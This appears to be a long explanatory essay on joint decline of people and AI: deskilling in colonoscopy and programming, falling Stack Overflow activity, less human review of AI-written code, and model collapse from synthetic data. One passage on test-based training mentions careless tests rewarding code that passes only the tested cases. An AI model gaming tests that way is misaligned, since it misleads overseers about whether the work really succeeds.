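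Four centres in Poland introduced such a system at the end of 2021 as part of a trial. It switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the endoscopists still did some colonoscopies without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared these unaided examinations with those from the three months before the centres introduced the AI. The 19 endoscopists averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

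Before the centres introduced the AI, the endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. It fell at all four centres, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference. But the endoscopists found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before.

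The obvious weakness of this before-and-after design is that it had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI, so anything else that changed at the same time could have caused the fall. The workload, for example, increased. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the endoscopists took to withdraw the instrument, which would have helped to show whether they were hurrying. The biggest falls came at the two centres with the highest initial rates, and unusually high figures tend to drop back even if nothing has changed.

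If the AI did cause the fall, the endoscopists may have become less attentive rather than less skilled. Three months is a short time to forget something practised for 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to the AI's help become less motivated and less focused without it, and they cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when the AI was on. A lapse of attention might be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but the study did not follow the endoscopists long enough to find out.

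The researchers became more cautious after publication. Two of them told GI & Hepatology News that the result "points to a genuine change in behavior", but in December 2025, replying to letters to the journal, three of them called the study "hypothesis-generating" and asked for trials to establish whether the effect was genuine. One of those letters, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), suggests a less worrying interpretation. If the AI reliably spots growths, endoscopists may sensibly spend less effort on scanning each image and more on making sure that the camera sees every part of the bowel. This only becomes unsafe if nobody keeps up the skills that the team will need when the AI is off or wrong.

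In a longer study, Okumura and colleagues followed endoscopists at one centre for three years and more than 4,700 colonoscopies, and found that the endoscopists' unaided detection did not get worse. According to *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial on the study, those who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved when working without the AI, while those who had started lower stayed about the same. The editorial also notes that the study team included developers of the AI system and that none of the endoscopists were classed as beginners.

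The two studies differ in length and setting, and neither assigned endoscopists at random to work with or without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. It is too early to say that AI makes endoscopists worse. The research has also hardly included beginners, who have the most to lose.

### How often would the machine have to fail?

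Even if the Polish result is right, the AI could still be worth using. Suppose that it raises detection by G percentage points when it is on, and that lost skill lowers detection by L points when it is off. Both figures are relative to what the endoscopist could do before the AI arrived. If the AI is unavailable for a fraction f of examinations, the gain and the loss cancel out when

f × L = (1 − f) × G, which gives f = G / (G + L).

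The Polish study gives a value of 6.0 points for L. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points, which gives a value for G. With these figures, the AI would have to be unavailable for more than 57% of examinations (8.1 / 14.1) before patients were worse off on average. If it were unavailable for only 5%, endoscopists would find adenomas in about 74 more patients per 1,000 than if AI had never been introduced.

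However, the result depends heavily on G. The trials compared examinations with and without AI, and some of the endoscopists working without it may already have become worse through using it. If their detection had fallen by the full 6.0 points, AI would raise it only 2.1 points above its original level.

In the Polish study, endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with the AI on, compared with 28.4% before it was introduced. The gap could be due to chance, but at face value it means that the AI made detection worse even while it was working.

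| Assumption about the AI | Gain when it is on (G) | Loss when it is off (L) | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trials measured its benefit correctly | 8.1 points | 6.0 points | Off for 57% of examinations |
| Lost skill inflated the benefit in the trials | 2.1 points | 6.0 points | Off for 26% of examinations |
| The Polish figures are right | −3.1 points | 6.0 points | None: patients are worse off from the start |

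The calculation also treats every failure as equally serious. That is reasonable for colonoscopy, where one unaided examination is much like another, but not for flying. As an invented example, automation might prevent one fatal accident in every million ordinary flights, while lost skill causes one extra fatal accident in every thousand flights on which the automation fails. Automation would then prevent more fatal accidents than lost skill caused as long as it failed on fewer than about one flight in 1,000.

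Both cases cover only the human half of joint decline. The autopilot on Air France 447 disconnected because of ice, not because autopilots had been getting worse, and in Poland the AI was off because the trial required it. In joint decline, the machine would fail more often while people became less able to replace it, so f and L would rise together. On the trial figures, even if endoscopists found nothing without the AI, it would have to be off for 22% of examinations before using it did more harm than good. But a hospital that had passed that point could not simply go back to working without the AI, because its endoscopists would no longer know how.

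### Practice without the machine

The obvious remedy is to make people practise. Bainbridge suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or use a simulator if that was impractical. At one plant she knew of, operators switched to manual control at night on their own initiative when no manager was there to stop them.

Casner and colleagues recommend more practice at navigating and diagnosing faults, and cite good evidence that computer-based simulators can help maintain these skills. But pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training did no better on the three faults than those who didn't. The researchers suspect that the training covers a few familiar failures, so pilots learn those and not how to approach a new one. Bainbridge had pointed out in 1983 that nobody can rehearse an unforeseen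 fault, so she wanted training to teach general strategies.

For endoscopists, van de Sande and colleagues propose scheduled periods of work or simulation with the AI off. They also propose measuring performance with and without AI separately, so that hospitals can detect a decline in unaided skill even when overall performance is good. Park and colleagues fitted a mathematical model to the pilot and endoscopist data. In their simulation, doing 20% of tasks without AI preserved much of people's ability.

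The Polish study gives reason to doubt that requiring practice without AI would prevent this decline. After the AI was introduced, the endoscopists still did 648 of the 1,382 colonoscopies (47%) without it. That is far more practice than anyone is likely to require, yet their unaided detection rate still fell. Either something other than lack of practice caused the fall, or working without the AI is not enough by itself for people to maintain their skills.

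Practicing on real patients without the AI also means missing some adenomas. Suppose again that the AI adds 8.1 points and is unavailable for 5% of examinations. Lost skill would then cause endoscopists to miss adenomas in about three patients per 1,000. If a hospital prevented this by switching the AI off for a tenth of the remaining examinations, endoscopists would miss adenomas in about eight patients per 1,000 whom the AI would have helped. If the AI adds only 2.1 points, that number falls to two, and the practice is worthwhile. A simulator avoids these misses, so there is a strong case for using one wherever it is realistic enough.

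Practice can only maintain what people have already learned, and so far the research has mostly tested people who learned to work without the machine. All 16 of Casner's pilots had considerable training in flying by hand, and the researchers warn that their findings may not hold if airlines cut that training. The operators of Bainbridge's day had run their plants by hand before automation arrived, and she likewise worried that their successors would lack those skills.

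## Programmers and coding agents: both halves in one field

Programming is the clearest current test of joint decline, because programmers and the AI models that write code could both get worse. The models learned from code, questions and answers that programmers published, so they might deteriorate if programmers did, whereas an autopilot doesn't deteriorate when pilots forget how to navigate. Programmers who can ask a model also have less reason to publish.

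For the loop to close, four things have to happen:

- programmers who rely on AI learn less;
- they add less to the public stock of programming knowledge;
- software gets worse because fewer people can check it;
- later models get worse because they learn from poorer material.

The evidence gets weaker towards the end of the list, and for the last item it points the other way.

### What programmers learn when AI helps

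In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) describe a randomized trial from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that helps a program do several things at once. Half got a chatbot that could see their code and write the whole solution on request. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to finish two tasks as fast as they could, and then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

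The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. That is about 15 percentage points, though the paper gives 17%. The gap appeared at every level of experience and was widest on debugging (finding out why code doesn't work). Programmers without AI had more practice at this, since their median participant ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group. The AI did not save a significant amount of time, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

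How people used the AI seems to have mattered a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
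| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Asked it again and again to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach. A curious programmer may both ask more questions and do better on quizzes. Still, the table gives some reason to think that AI users can learn a library if they try to understand it, and that this adds only a few minutes.

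The trial lasted about an hour and measured what people failed to learn, not what they forgot. Its pilots also showed that such research is becoming hard to do. In an early pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and in the next, about 25% still did so after a warning.

Later experiments found similar gaps. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 54 computer science students built a web game resembling noughts and crosses. Some used a coding agent, which edits the user's files directly, and others used a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets. The agent users completed more of the task but did much worse on questions about their own code. When the students then had to add features without the agent, the agent users did only slightly better, even though they started from better code. Among students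 whose first versions were equally good, the agent users did worse.

With the agent, novices also handed in code as accurate as the experts', although they understood less of it. A manager or teacher who looked only at the finished program couldn't have told the two groups apart.

Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, compared students who had ChatGPT with students who had ordinary web search. The ChatGPT users scored 89% on the programming tasks, against 69% for the others. But they remembered less about the tasks and their solutions, scoring 41% against 53% on a recall test straight afterwards and 39% against 52% two days later. The two groups forgot at about the same rate, so the ChatGPT users had taken in less to begin with.

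Research on whole courses is less worrying. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies with 1,069 learners. When the final test barred AI, learners who had studied with it did about as well as those who hadn't (a difference of −0.06 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.36 to 0.24). *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) summarises a trial that gave some children aged 10 to 17 AI over ten sessions of Python. They did far better during practice than the children without AI, and scored almost the same on a test where no one could use it (61.3% against 62.9%).

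Programmers who let AI do a task learn less from it, but courses that include AI don't necessarily turn out worse programmers. Students have exams to prepare for and teachers who make them practise, while a junior programmer with a deadline may have neither. Most of the course studies tested chatbots rather than coding agents, which Shen and Tamkin expect to harm learning more because they require less of the user. Nobody has yet followed working programmers for several years to see whether they lose skills they once had.

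### Fewer questions in public

Since 2008, programmers have asked and answered each other's questions on the website Stack Overflow. Anyone can read the answers, and AI companies have used them widely as training material. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives these counts from the site's own database:

| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016, the busiest year | 2,183,926 |
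| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

The 1,442 questions asked in July 2026 were 0.7% of the number asked in March 2014, the busiest month. July had slightly more questions than June, so the decline may be nearing its end, if only because so few questions are still being asked.

The yearly total had already fallen by 39% from its peak when OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Many users found the site unwelcoming, and moderators often closed newcomers' questions. To separate ChatGPT's effect from these older problems, *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares Stack Overflow with similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. An early version, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*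 (2023), lists four such sites. Two cover university and research mathematics. The other two, the Russian-language Stack Overflow and the Chinese site Segmentfault, cover programming but serve countries where ChatGPT was not officially available. Activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, according to *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026), and fell most for the most widely used programming languages.

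In the months after ChatGPT appeared, the site seemed to be losing mainly questions it could spare. Research described in Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* found that questions on well-covered topics fell by 13.4%, while questions that combined topics in a new way rose by 3.9%, or about 1,672 a month. If people had kept asking the novel questions in public and taken only the routine ones to a chatbot, the stock of knowledge would have suffered little. But in July 2026 the site received fewer questions in total than that monthly increase, so most of the novel questions have gone too.

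The archive of about 24 million questions is still there, but it is ageing and has little on tools that appeared after people stopped asking. Programmers still solve new problems, but they solve many of them in private conversations with a chatbot, where other programmers cannot find the solutions. The company that runs the chatbot may be able to learn from those conversations, in which case its models can still gain the knowledge even though it isn't public.

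Something similar may be happening on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. *Coding Alone?* followed individual developers and found that their output had become less closely tied to how much they took part in public review and discussion.

### AI-written contributions to open-source projects

AI helps people produce more public code, however. Open-source projects publish their code and let outsiders propose changes, called pull requests, which the project's maintainers normally review before accepting. Review catches mistakes and helps programmers learn from each other and keep up with what the code does.

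*On Autopilot?* (2026) examined pull requests that people wrote with AI. People with no ownership of the code they were changing submitted 67.5% of them, and projects closed most of them without an explicit review. Maintainers normally check strangers' work more closely than core members' work, but among these AI-assisted pull requests, changes from people with little ownership went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

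*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 public code repositories from organisations that work on AI. By the end of the study period, at least 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such traces, the same share as in early 2024, before coding agents came into use. For pull requests with traces of AI, the share was typically about eight percentage points lower.

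Weighting the figures by contributor removes that gap, which suggests that a few very active people account for it. Humans reviewed fewer than 30% of the pull requests from people who run fleets of agents, but even in early 2024 they reviewed only about half of this group's pull requests. Most maintainers are therefore still reading most contributions, and the risk lies with a small number of people who produce a lot of code that nobody else reads.

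The second link therefore holds for questions and probably for discussion, but for code only in the sense that people write a smaller share of new code.

### More code than people can check

The best evidence on quality comes from a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer asked in June 2025 for twice as many accepted pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, 2.09 times as many, and by the end the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-written. AI probably did not cause the whole increase. The researchers attributed a 1.46-fold rise to it when they compared each developer only with colleagues in the same month.

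Quality did not visibly collapse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change, a sign that something had gone wrong, stayed flat or fell slightly. The share the company accepted drifted down from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call essentially flat. AI-written changes also didn't seem to need more fixes in the two weeks after the company accepted them.

But the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers commented on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%. They approved the rest without comment or never saw them. The total number of pull requests more than tripled, so people still reviewed over twice as many as before, but the number that no human reviewed grew roughly ninefold.

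An acceptance rate is a poor measure of quality when reviewers have become less demanding. He and his colleagues also point out that their measures miss many defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain, which may take years to cause trouble. The company was a favourable case, with unlimited AI tools and many new projects. In its older code, where a programmer most needs to know how the parts fit together, the increase in output was small and could have been due to chance.

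Much of the extra code never reaches users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 GitHub developers and found that AI raised their coding activity by up to 180%. According to MIT Sloan, this led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. App stores gained a moderate number of new apps, but total app use did not rise.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the steps that people still have to do. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, a low figure, which means that more of one makes up for very little of the other. A standard economic formula gives an idea of the scale. Suppose, for illustration, that AI and human effort count equally and both start at 1. Then

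output = (½ × AI⁻³ + ½ × human⁻³)^(−1/3),

where the exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) / 0.25. If AI effort triples, output rises by 24%. Unlimited AI raises it by only 26%. If human effort halves, output falls to 37% below where it started, however much AI is available.

This estimate quantifies mutual dependence. If programmers worked the same hours but got half as much done because they had lost their skills, the formula would give the same 37% loss. But the estimate reflects the tools developers were using at the time of Demirer and colleagues' study, and an AI that could also review, test and release software reliably would need people less. The company in He and colleagues' study was already moving in that direction.

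So far, only half of the third link has appeared. People check a smaller share of the code, but the software hasn't measurably got worse.

### Have the coding models got worse?

Coding models improved in 2025 even though Stack Overflow received 92% fewer questions that year than in 2022, which suggests that they did not need a steady supply of new human answers. He et al. note that vendors' tests and independent evaluations indicated a large advance with Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and that working programmers also regarded it as one. The month after its release, Stack Overflow received 3,314 questions. At the company He et al. studied, the share of AI-written pull requests rose fastest after that release.

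The effect on coding activity also grew with each generation of tools. Demirer and colleagues put it at 40% for autocomplete (which suggests the next few lines), 140% for agents that work alongside the programmer, and 180% for agents that work on their own. Better models and better design both contributed to this growth. Maier and colleagues found no increase in measured productivity gains between 2022 and 2025, but a model can improve without making its users faster, especially if they are waiting for someone to review their work.

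The archive of old questions could be hiding some of the damage, since models can still learn from it and most programmers still use languages it covers. But a more important reason to doubt that coding models will run short of human text is that they no longer learn only from text.

Bergh and Vassar graded their students' programs automatically, by running each one on various inputs and checking whether it gave the right result. AI companies can train a model in much the same way. They give it a programming task and a set of tests, and the model makes many attempts. A computer runs the tests on each attempt, and the training adjusts the model to make attempts like the ones that passed more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error.

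Suppose a model has to write a function that finds the date 30 days after a given one, and one of the tests uses a date in late January of a leap year. Code that ignores leap years fails that test, even if nobody has ever discussed the mistake online. The model doesn't need a human solution to copy, because running the tests reveals the mistake. Forster's lecturers, who only copied each other, had no such check.

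The method still needs people, but their work is now to choose the tasks, decide what the software should do, and make sure the tests catch what matters. Careless tests can reward a program that gives the right answers only for the dates in those tests. Some qualities are hard to test. A computer can check that an app opens without crashing, but not that anyone will want to use it. The app stores that Demirer and colleagues studied filled up with new apps without any rise in use. It is just as hard to check automatically whether other programmers will be able to understand and change the code in five years.

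Programmers and models could still decline together in a narrower way. People who never learned to debug would probably write worse tests, and models would then learn to pass those tests. The trials found their largest gaps in roughly the skills that writing tests requires. But writing good tests for a handful of AI companies would take far fewer skilled people than answering two million questions a year did, and AI can help with the tests. There is no sign that any company has run out of people who can write them.

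Models may also handle new tools better than the decline in public questions suggests. Shen and Tamkin chose Trio partly because Stack Overflow had relatively few questions about it, yet their chatbot could write complete, correct solutions to both tasks. This is weak evidence because the tasks were short and came with instructions, but documentation can replace some of what programmers used to tell each other.

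### What would show the loop closing

| Link | Does it hold in 2026? | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| **Skill** | Yes for learning from a single task; unknown over a career | The same programmers, tested without AI every year |
| **Shared knowledge** | Yes for public questions; not for the amount of public code | How much people publish about tools released since 2023 |
| **Quality** | Not yet, though people check a smaller share of the code | How many deliberately planted faults reviewers catch |
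| **Models** | No | Successive models on new tools that people rarely discuss in public |

None of these measurements alone would show joint decline, because programmers could get worse while the models more than made up for it. In 2026 that is the more plausible reading of the evidence. A company could distinguish between the two with a yearly repair exercise, using recent faults from its own systems divided into three sets of equal difficulty. Programmers would repair one set without AI, AI agents would repair another without programmers, and the two would repair the third together. If the programmers' score fell while the other two rose, programmers would be losing skill while AI made up for it. The company would have evidence of joint decline only if all three scores fell.

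Even then, the models could have got worse for some other reason, such as a company cutting its spending on training. Researchers would have to show that the models had declined most where people had stopped contributing. Older programming languages would make a poor test, because questions fell furthest for the most popular ones, which also have the largest archives. A better test would compare two new libraries that are equally difficult and well documented, one that programmers discuss in public and one that they ask chatbots about. If each new generation of models did worse on the second library but not on the first, that would be the first real evidence for the last link.

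## Models trained on the output of models

A computer can test a program by running it, which helps to explain why coding models improved while programmers published less. It can't check a biography or a description of a rare disease this way. Models learn to write these from existing text, and a growing share of that text comes from earlier models. If this makes later models worse, AI systems could begin to decline even while their hardware works perfectly.

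Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) provide the best-known evidence for model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature*. They distinguish two stages. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare things. In late collapse, its output has little variety left and barely resembles the original data.

### How rare things disappear

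Suppose one in every 500 sentences about birds mentions the corncrake. A model learns this frequency exactly and writes 1,000 sentences about birds. On average two will mention the corncrake, but there is a 14% chance that none will (0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.135). If none do, a new model trained only on those sentences will never mention the bird, and neither will any model trained on its output.

If only one sentence mentions the corncrake, the new model will mention the bird at half the true rate. The chance that none of the next 1,000 sentences mention it then rises to 37%. The frequency can also rise by chance, but it can't recover once it reaches zero, so over enough generations rare things disappear.

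Shumailov and colleagues describe two further sources of error. A model may be too simple for its data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks. The training method may also be biased. The next model then learns the resulting errors.

The process can be very slow. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated how long a word survives if each model learns word frequencies only from the previous model's output. A word that appeared 1,000 times in the original text has a better than 99.99% chance of lasting 100 generations, while a word that appeared twice has a chance of a few per cent.

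### A worked example with heights

The spread of a set of numbers can shrink in the same way. Suppose people's heights follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. The variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is therefore 100.

Suppose a researcher measures the heights of n people and fits a normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes those heights most probable. The fitted mean is the average of the n heights, and the fitted variance is their average squared distance from that mean. The researcher then draws n new heights from the fitted curve, fits another curve to them, and repeats the process.

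The fitted variance tends to be slightly too small, because any sample lies closer to its own average than to the true mean. Its expected value is (1 − 1/n) times the variance of the curve that the sample came from. After k generations,

expected variance = 100 × (1 − 1/n)ᵏ.

After 100 generations, about 37% of the variance is left with n = 100, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, and about 90% with n = 1,000. The fitted mean also drifts, because each generation starts from the previous one's estimate. With n = 100, it will typically be about 8 cm from 170 cm after 100 generations.

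The loss is greatest at the extremes. At first, about one person in 44 is taller than 190 cm. If the variance falls to 37 and the mean stays at 170 cm, only about one in 2,000 is.

Statisticians often correct the fitted variance by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, which keeps its expected value constant. Suresh and colleagues prove that this doesn't prevent collapse. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but equal percentage gains and losses don't cancel out. For example, a rise of 50% followed by a fall of 50% leaves 75% of the original variance. The variance therefore shrinks towards zero in every run, while the average stays up because of a few runs in which the variance is temporarily huge. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that the single run matters more than the average, because a company trains one series of models,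 not thousands.

### The experiment in Nature

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They first trained it further on real Wikipedia articles, which reduced its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 115 to 34. At a perplexity of 34, a model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely words.

The model then wrote a continuation for every passage in the articles, which gave the researchers an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on this dataset, had that model write another, and continued this way for nine generations. They ran the whole series five times.

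Models that learned only from generated text became worse at predicting the real articles. When the researchers mixed in a random 10% of the original text at each generation, the models got only slightly worse. Even without the original text, the decline may have levelled off. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, looked at the results in an earlier version of the paper, where perplexity rose, fell slightly and settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

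The generated text became more typical overall, but it also began to include strange passages that the first model would never have written. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a repetitive list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. To test whether such repetition was causing the collapse, the researchers penalised the models for repeating themselves, which doubled their perplexity.

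Part of the damage may have come from generating the text with beam search. This method looks for the most likely continuation, so unusual wording had little chance of reaching the next generation of models.

### Keeping the old data

In these examples, each model's output replaces most or all of the data before it. But AI companies have no reason to throw away the text they have already collected, so *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares the effects of replacing old data and of adding to it.

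They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each model write as many new stories as the collection contained. When the new stories replaced the old ones, every later model predicted the original stories less well. When the new stories joined the old ones, later models did as well as the first or better. This held for models of 9 million to 125 million parameters. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written TinyStories, so the "real" data in this experiment were synthetic too.)

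Accumulation also gives each model more data, which might have explained the result. To check, the researchers enlarged the purely synthetic datasets to the same size. Models trained on them still got worse, though more slowly, so keeping the original stories helped beyond providing more data.

They then worked out why in a much simpler model, a chain of linear regressions. Each regression fits a straight-line relationship to data and generates noisy data for the next. If E is the error of the first one, the error after n generations is

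- E × n if new data replace the old;
- E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) if new data join the old.

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

| Generation | Error if data are replaced | Error if data accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × E | 1 × E |
| 2 | 2 × E | 1.25 × E |
| 10 | 10 × E | 1.55 × E |
| 100 | 100 × E | 1.63 × E |

When each new batch is added to the old data instead of replacing it, the tenth batch makes up a tenth of the data when it arrives, so it has a tenth of the influence of the first. Because errors are squared, it adds a hundredth as much error. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the result to other statistical models.

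Accumulating data does not always prevent collapse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation protects well-behaved models, but that some models still collapse severely. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' own experiment with pictures of faces, error kept rising slowly under accumulation. The later models still produced both men and women, but glasses and accessories seemed to have disappeared.

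A company also may not be able to train on all the data it has kept. *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) studied a compromise in which data accumulate but each model trains on only a sample of them. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, error appears to level off in that case too, although nobody had proved it when they wrote.

### Eight meanings of collapse

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict this. It finds that collapse generally persists when real and synthetic data are mixed, unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero, and that collapse can be worse in bigger models.

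Much of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some papers use the term for any increase in error compared with training on real data alone, and others only for error that grows without limit. An error that settles at 1.64 times its original value counts as collapse only under the first of these definitions. In one experiment, Alemohammad and colleagues (2023) trained an image model whose error doubled within five generations and then levelled off. They called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulating data prevents it.

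Other definitions concern the loss of variety or rare cases, or the appearance of things that don't exist in the real data. A model can do well by one of these definitions and badly by another.

Schaeffer and colleagues then asked which results apply to the largest models, whose developers keep old data, add more and filter it. They concluded that average error was unlikely to increase catastrophically. They did expect rare material to disappear, but could not say how much or how fast. They also estimated the time to total collapse, when only one word is left, using a simple model in which each generation copies word frequencies from the last. With as much text as people have published, developers could train trillions of models before that happened, but rare words would disappear much sooner.

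An increase in error that levels off matters less for joint decline than one that continues. A society could live with models that are somewhat worse than they might have been, especially if other improvements more than make up the difference.

### How much synthetic text, and can anyone filter it?

All of this depends on how much synthetic text gets into the training data. In February 2024, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that its models generated about 100 billion words a day. Schaeffer and colleagues cite this as a thousandth of all the words humanity produces. But that fraction doesn't measure the synthetic share of the web, since many of the generated words appear only in private chats.

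*Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (Wang, 2026) treats synthetic text as an infection that passes back and forth between models and text collections. Wang uses public estimates of how common AI text is to set up three scenarios, and contamination spreads in all of them, though Wang calls the figures illustrative. The ability to detect synthetic text affects the outcome more than anything else in Wang's model.

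A detector doesn't have to be perfect, but it becomes less useful as synthetic text becomes more common. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) gives a formula for this. If a is the share of human text before filtering, r the share of human text that the filter wrongly rejects, and s the share of synthetic text that it wrongly accepts, then

human share after filtering = a(1 − r) / [a(1 − r) + (1 − a)s].

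As an invented example, take a filter that rejects 10% of human text and lets through 20% of synthetic text:

| Human text before filtering | Human text after filtering |
|---|---|
| 90% | 98% |
| 50% | 82% |
| 10% | 33% |
| 1% | 4% |

The filter also throws away a tenth of the human text. If it tends to reject a particular kind of writing, such as the plain prose of instruction manuals, later models will see less of that kind. *SynthSentry* (Myakala and Namburi, 2026) describes a way to screen a collection of text for signs of AI writing, such as a narrow vocabulary and a shortage of rare phrases. In a small test, synthetic text had not reduced accuracy in the first place, and removing more text than was synthetic risked doing harm.

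The source of synthetic text also matters. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from one another. A model can learn entirely from another model's output without collapsing, as long as the other model keeps learning from stable sources. Collapse spreads from models that no longer learn from such sources, directly or indirectly.

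Another option is to check synthetic data before training on it. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* shows that an external verifier, either a person or a better model, can prevent collapse by adding information that the model lacks. The tests that coding models have to pass also act as a verifier. In history or medicine, the verifier needs to know the subject, so this remedy would weaken if experts lost their skills and no better model could replace them.

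Recent experiments suggest that real data are still useful. *When Does Generating More Help?* (2026) compared ways of enlarging a set of training questions in physics and mathematics, and found that adding a new real question generally helped more than generating further answers to old ones. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how much synthetic material AI agents can learn from before their success rate falls 5% below what real data alone would give. That point came at 1.4 synthetic examples per real one for records of an agent's own attempts at a task, 3.4 for tasks, and 9.4 for the simulated environments in which agents work. Below these ratios, synthetic data did little harm or helped.

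### The models have kept improving

So far, models have become much better while synthetic text has spread. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many test results into a single capabilities index. The best score has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. It went from 136.6 for o1-mini that month to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that progress had sped up from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards.

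This is strong evidence that AI systems are not already getting worse overall, but weaker evidence that synthetic text does no harm. Epoch AI notes that the faster progress roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, which relies less on existing text. Companies may have gained more from reinforcement learning than they lost through worse text.

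Models without such reasoning are a better guide to the effect of text. They improved more slowly, by 6 points a year, and most of that improvement came after ChatGPT's release. However, the last of them to set a record in Epoch AI's table is GPT-4.5, from February 2025, so the comparison can't show the effect of later web text.

### What an average can hide

An average score can rise while rare knowledge disappears. A test might have 1,000 questions, 950 on common subjects and 50 on obscure ones. If an old model gets 80% of the common questions right and 40% of the obscure ones, its total is 780. If a new model gets 90% and 10%, its total is 860. The score has gone up by eight percentage points, although the new model has lost three quarters of the old one's obscure knowledge.

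To detect this, researchers would have to score the obscure questions separately. Wu and colleagues' prediction about unfamiliar problems needs the same kind of test.

AA-Omniscience at least measures factual knowledge separately from general ability. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did much better on it, mainly because its hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51%. This rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have admitted that it didn't know. Accuracy rose only modestly, so the model mainly got better at recognising the limits of its knowledge. The rise in accuracy is evidence against a decline in knowledge, although a single score for all facts could hide a loss of the rarest ones.

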